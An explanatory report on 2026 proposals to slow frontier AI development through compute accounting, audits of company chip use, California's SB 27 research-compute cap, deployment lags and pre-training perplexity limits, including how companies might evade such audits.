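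Training a leading model takes so much computation that most of the world's computers contribute too little to matter, according to Kryś and colleagues. At its peak, the volunteer network Folding@home was only as fast as about 2,400 H100s, and a single large data centre has many times that number. An authority that tracked specialised AI chips could therefore ignore nearly all other computers and still know who was able to train the largest models.

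Mueller's objection has more force for smaller runs. In theory, a network as fast as Folding@home could pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk within 100 days. The number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability also keeps falling. If algorithms improve at the pace Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 12,500 in two years. Chip controls can therefore limit who trains the most capable models of the day, but they cannot keep others from reaching a particular level of ability for long.

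## Company-wide compute accounts in the 2026 proposals to slow AI development

Export controls can limit how many chips a company gets, and a registry can show which ones it owns, but neither restricts how the company uses them. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group that wrote Plan A, proposed rules that would. Leading AI companies would account for every hour their chips run, then move much of that time from capability research (work that makes models more capable) to other uses such as serving customers.

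Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, uses "pacing" for any measure that delays the point at which AI reaches a given level of capability. The first step would be verified compute allocation disclosures, in which companies regularly report how they divide their compute between uses and outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any rule short of switching the chips off needs such accounts. For example, a rule might make a company wait some months before using a new model in its own research. Auditors could confirm that the company complies on the chips they can see, but it could still run the new model on chips they don't know about.

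In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested fixed minimum shares of compute: 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety work. Auditors would then not have to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company would gain little from labelling capability research as safety work if its competitors could read it. The think tank IFP prefers a conditional version, in which companies move compute and staff only after automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk.

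### How a company would draw up the accounts

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure in detail.

1. The company logs every workload, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. A research entry also includes the code, the data and any further jobs or AI agents that the work started. An entry for customer service includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the company will train on the results.
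2. It converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Judged by 16-bit speed, an hour on an A100 counts as about 0.32 hours on an H100.
3. It sorts the work into categories, using both AI classifiers and human reviewers. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also makes them safer.
4. It estimates how much compute was idle, including spare machines, breakdowns and racks not yet in service.
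5. It publishes the share of each category, perhaps every two weeks, along with its conversion rates and an estimate of the error.
6. An outside auditor verifies the figures.

The conversion in step 2 can change the result considerably. Suppose a company has 50,000 chips of each of two types that are equally useful for its research, but one type has half the rated speed of the other. If all the research runs on the slower type, it uses half the chips but accounts for only a third of the reported compute. Two such types could easily be equally useful for reinforcement learning, where generating text depends more on a chip's memory than on its rated speed.

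Dean and Larsen also admit that capability research is hard to define precisely. As a safeguard, each report would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as something else, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If mislabelled projects made up a tenth of the compute used by all such projects, the chance of drawing at least one would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If they made up only a hundredth, the chance would be 26% for each report, but fresh samples every two weeks would almost certainly include one within a year. Somebody would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

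### From 66% to 20%

Dean and Larsen illustrate the method with an imaginary company that cuts its capability research by more than two-thirds.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
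| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the headline figures of 66% and 20%. If the company had 500,000 H100-equivalents, the number used for capabilities would fall from 330,000 to 100,000. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers, so the company can earn money from most of the chips it moves off research.

Progress would probably slow by less than the compute does. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

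(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour stays the same, cutting compute from 66% to 20% reduces the rate of progress to (20/66)^0.45, or about 58%, of what it was. But AI agents do a growing part of the labour, and they run on the same chips. If their work shrank in proportion to the compute and human researchers contributed nothing, progress would fall to 30% of its former rate. The true figure would probably be between the two.

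A cap on the share of compute used for research also doesn't limit the total. The company in the example could regain its old amount of research compute with 3.3 times as many chips, which would take about 21 months if its stock of chips doubled every year. Dean and Larsen estimate that a somewhat stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They consider a year too short to make AI safe and would use it to negotiate something more durable, such as Plan A or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty.

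*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a company can take compute for safety research from its customers instead of from capability research. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% probability of leading to catastrophe, taking compute from customers early on reduced the probability to 51%. That was within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cut capability research. The result depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. It still suggests that the accounts should show safety research separately, because a company could comply with a cap on capability research by serving more customers and doing nothing extra for safety.

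### Why the number of sites does not matter

These accounts suit distributed training because they cover a company's chips wherever they are. A company that splits its chips between four sites reports the same total as one that keeps them together, regardless of how fast the links between sites are. If a site joins a training run at night and serves customers during the day, as newer methods allow, the log records each hour in the right category.

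A company-wide compute cap covers experiments and the attempts that models generate for reinforcement learning, wherever they run. Under a training-compute threshold, a developer can use any amount of compute on experiments as long as each model stays below the limit. A distributed run needs extra compute, so under a company-wide cap it uses up more of the company's research allowance.

Distributed training can even help an auditor check the log. Decoupled DiLoCo's synchroniser logs token counts. If a site reports far more chip-hours than those tokens would need, it may have used some of its chips for other work.

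### The 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen consider their basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. This estimate comes from their reasoning about how companies might cheat and what would catch them, not from a real audit, since no company has put the full scheme into practice. They also say they published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

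If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, a reported share of 20% could actually be 26%. In the example with 500,000 H100-equivalents, the difference is 30,000 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, these could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is California's threshold for a frontier model and more than it took to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Accounts with this margin of error could therefore show that a company had greatly reduced its research, but could not rule out that it had secretly trained a leading model.

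*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on LessWrong, raises a related objection.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that inspectors need evidence about each workload, because checking only overall figures, such as the split between training and running models, is not enough to prevent covert development. Dean and Larsen's log contains an entry for each workload, although the public sees only the totals. But the company's own software writes those entries. The essay assumes that the two sides are hostile states, whereas an auditor of a domestic company can question its staff and rely on courts to punish false statements.

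Opinions differ on how soon such checks could begin. The UN's *verification of frontier ai* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or soon. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. They can both be right, because a cooperative company can already count its chip-hours, but proving to a distrustful outsider what each chip computed takes equipment still in development.

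### Chips missing from the accounts

Lifland divides the auditor's task into two parts: checking that the company uses the compute the auditor can see as it claims, and checking that it has no other compute. Even a perfect log of 500,000 chips is misleading if the company has 560,000. The missing chips might be at an undeclared site, belong to an affiliate or be rented from a provider not listed in the accounts. Distributed training makes such chips more useful because they can contribute to a large run without being near the others.

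An auditor could look for them by comparing the log with records kept for other reasons. Suppose the purchase and rental records, minus sales and disposals, show 560,000 chips, and each running chip draws 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. Each running chip would then use 864 kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month. If the month's electricity bills add up to about 467 million kilowatt-hours, they imply about 540,000 running chips.

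| Record | Chips implied |
|---|---|
| The company's workload log | 500,000 |
| Electricity bills | 540,000 |
| Purchases and rentals, minus sales and disposals | 560,000 |

The 20,000 chips that the company has bought but does not seem to be running may have an innocent explanation, such as a lack of electricity. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports claims that Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment a month, although some sites had no electricity for it. An auditor could check this explanation by visiting the company's warehouse and counting the boxes.

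The 40,000 chips that seem to be running without appearing in the log are more suspicious. But if each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts, the same bills imply only about 498,000 chips and the gap disappears. Power use varies with the weather, the cooling system and how hard the chips work, so an inspector relying on bills alone could easily miss a 6% discrepancy. Bills are more useful for finding large gaps, or a hall of supposedly idle machines that draws full power.

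Electricity bills also don't help the auditor find an undisclosed site, because the company can leave out both the site's chips and its bills. Purchase records are more useful, since the supplier's invoices still include the chips sent to that site. The auditor should get these figures directly from the suppliers, as financial auditors do when they ask a bank to confirm a balance. A chip registry would give the auditor another list that the company did not write. When a company rents chips, the cloud provider usually pays for the electricity, so the auditor would need the provider's records of chip-hours and the company's payments to the provider.

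Finer measurements could help check what known chips are doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies whether the electric current flowing into a chip matches the work its owner has declared. The comparison requires reference measurements and can fail without warning if those measurements are incomplete or corrupt. It also needs a sensor at the chip, so it cannot find chips at an undeclared site.

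Even a complete inventory would miss some compute, because a company could pay another firm to run experiments or generate training data and receive only the results. Dean and Larsen want companies to state in their reports that they do not do this. The August proposal would ban companies under a cap from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. An auditor would have to look for such arrangements in contracts and payments, because the company's own chips and electricity bills would look normal.

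### Networks that belong to no company

Company-wide compute accounts would be of little use for a network like the one that trained Covenant-72B. Each participant could log how their own machines were used, but nobody would have a duty to combine the logs or the right to audit them. The organisers knew how many updates they had accepted, but not what else the participants' chips were doing.

A cap on the share of compute used for research would also make little sense for such a network. A network that exists only to train a model devotes all its compute to capability research, so a 20% cap would amount to a ban unless the network found customers to serve. If the cap applied to each participant, a large company could lend the network a small part of its chips and stay well within its allowance. An authority would do better to count the total compute used in the training run.

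A network could also work with a company by generating attempts for its reinforcement learning and sending back only text, as INTELLECT-2's scattered nodes did. The company's inventory would be accurate, but part of its research would happen elsewhere. A ban on buying AI-generated data would cover this if the company paid for the work, but probably not if the network published the data for anyone to use.

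### California's proposed cap

California may be the first to turn these ideas into law. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. The bill would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier AI research from April 2027, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It does not yet give the percentage. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These developers would also have to publish how they allocate their compute.

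Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they see several weaknesses:

- The cap covers only work with models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. Better algorithms make those smaller models more capable every year.
- Independent verification of the reports would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.
- Developers could choose how to measure their compute and which chips to assign to research, and so lower the share they report.
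- Start-ups could do research with a large developer's models outside the cap, and the results might find their way back to the developer.

The $1 billion test would exclude today's decentralised projects by a wide margin, since Covenant-72B cost only a few million dollars to train.

### Limits on which models a company may use

SB 27 would also impose a deployment lag, a waiting period before a company can use a new model to automate its own research. The company could meanwhile test the model and offer it to customers. Like a cap, a lag applies wherever the chips are. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about equal to lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect later, when AI does most of the research. A lag may be harder to enforce on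 scattered chips, since copies of a model can work at separate sites with almost no communication. Auditors would need the same complete inventory to be sure no hidden site was using the new model.

### Limits on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting the models themselves. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity is

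exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where T is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum.

An examiner can measure perplexity by running the finished model on a test text, without a chip inventory and without knowing how many chips trained the model or where they were. But the examiner has to know that the model exists, and a company could use undeclared chips to train a model with perplexity below the limit and never submit it.

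Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider such a limit a good idea but weaker than other ways of pacing. One of their objections is that companies could manipulate the measure. For example, a model that gave zero probability to every token containing the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones, so they would have to inspect the training code and data and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

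Even honest companies could get different results because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 8. Another model that splits it into 200 tokens and predicts the whole passage equally well has a perplexity of 8^(250/200), or about 13.5. Examiners can correct for this by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens. Pachocki said that comparing laboratories is difficult, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared test.

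Larsen and colleagues worry more about an "overhang", a store of unused progress. If companies kept improving their algorithms while the limit was in force, they could advance very quickly once it ended, and someone might steal the improvements in the meantime. Compute caps have a similar problem, because a company can move its chips back to research. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms.

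A perplexity limit also leaves out what a model learns after pre-training, as Pachocki himself acknowledged. Larsen and colleagues think further training could plausibly turn today's pre-trained models into superhuman AI researchers. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan is also concerned about the omission and expects a limit to push companies towards reinforcement learning. He also objected that companies could easily game the measure. A company-wide compute cap would count reinforcement learning if the accounts included the machines used for it.

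Anyone can measure the perplexity of a decentralised model with open weights without the organisers' help, even during training if the project publishes intermediate versions. But the limit would be an agreement between developers, so a network whose participants had not signed it could keep training past the limit.
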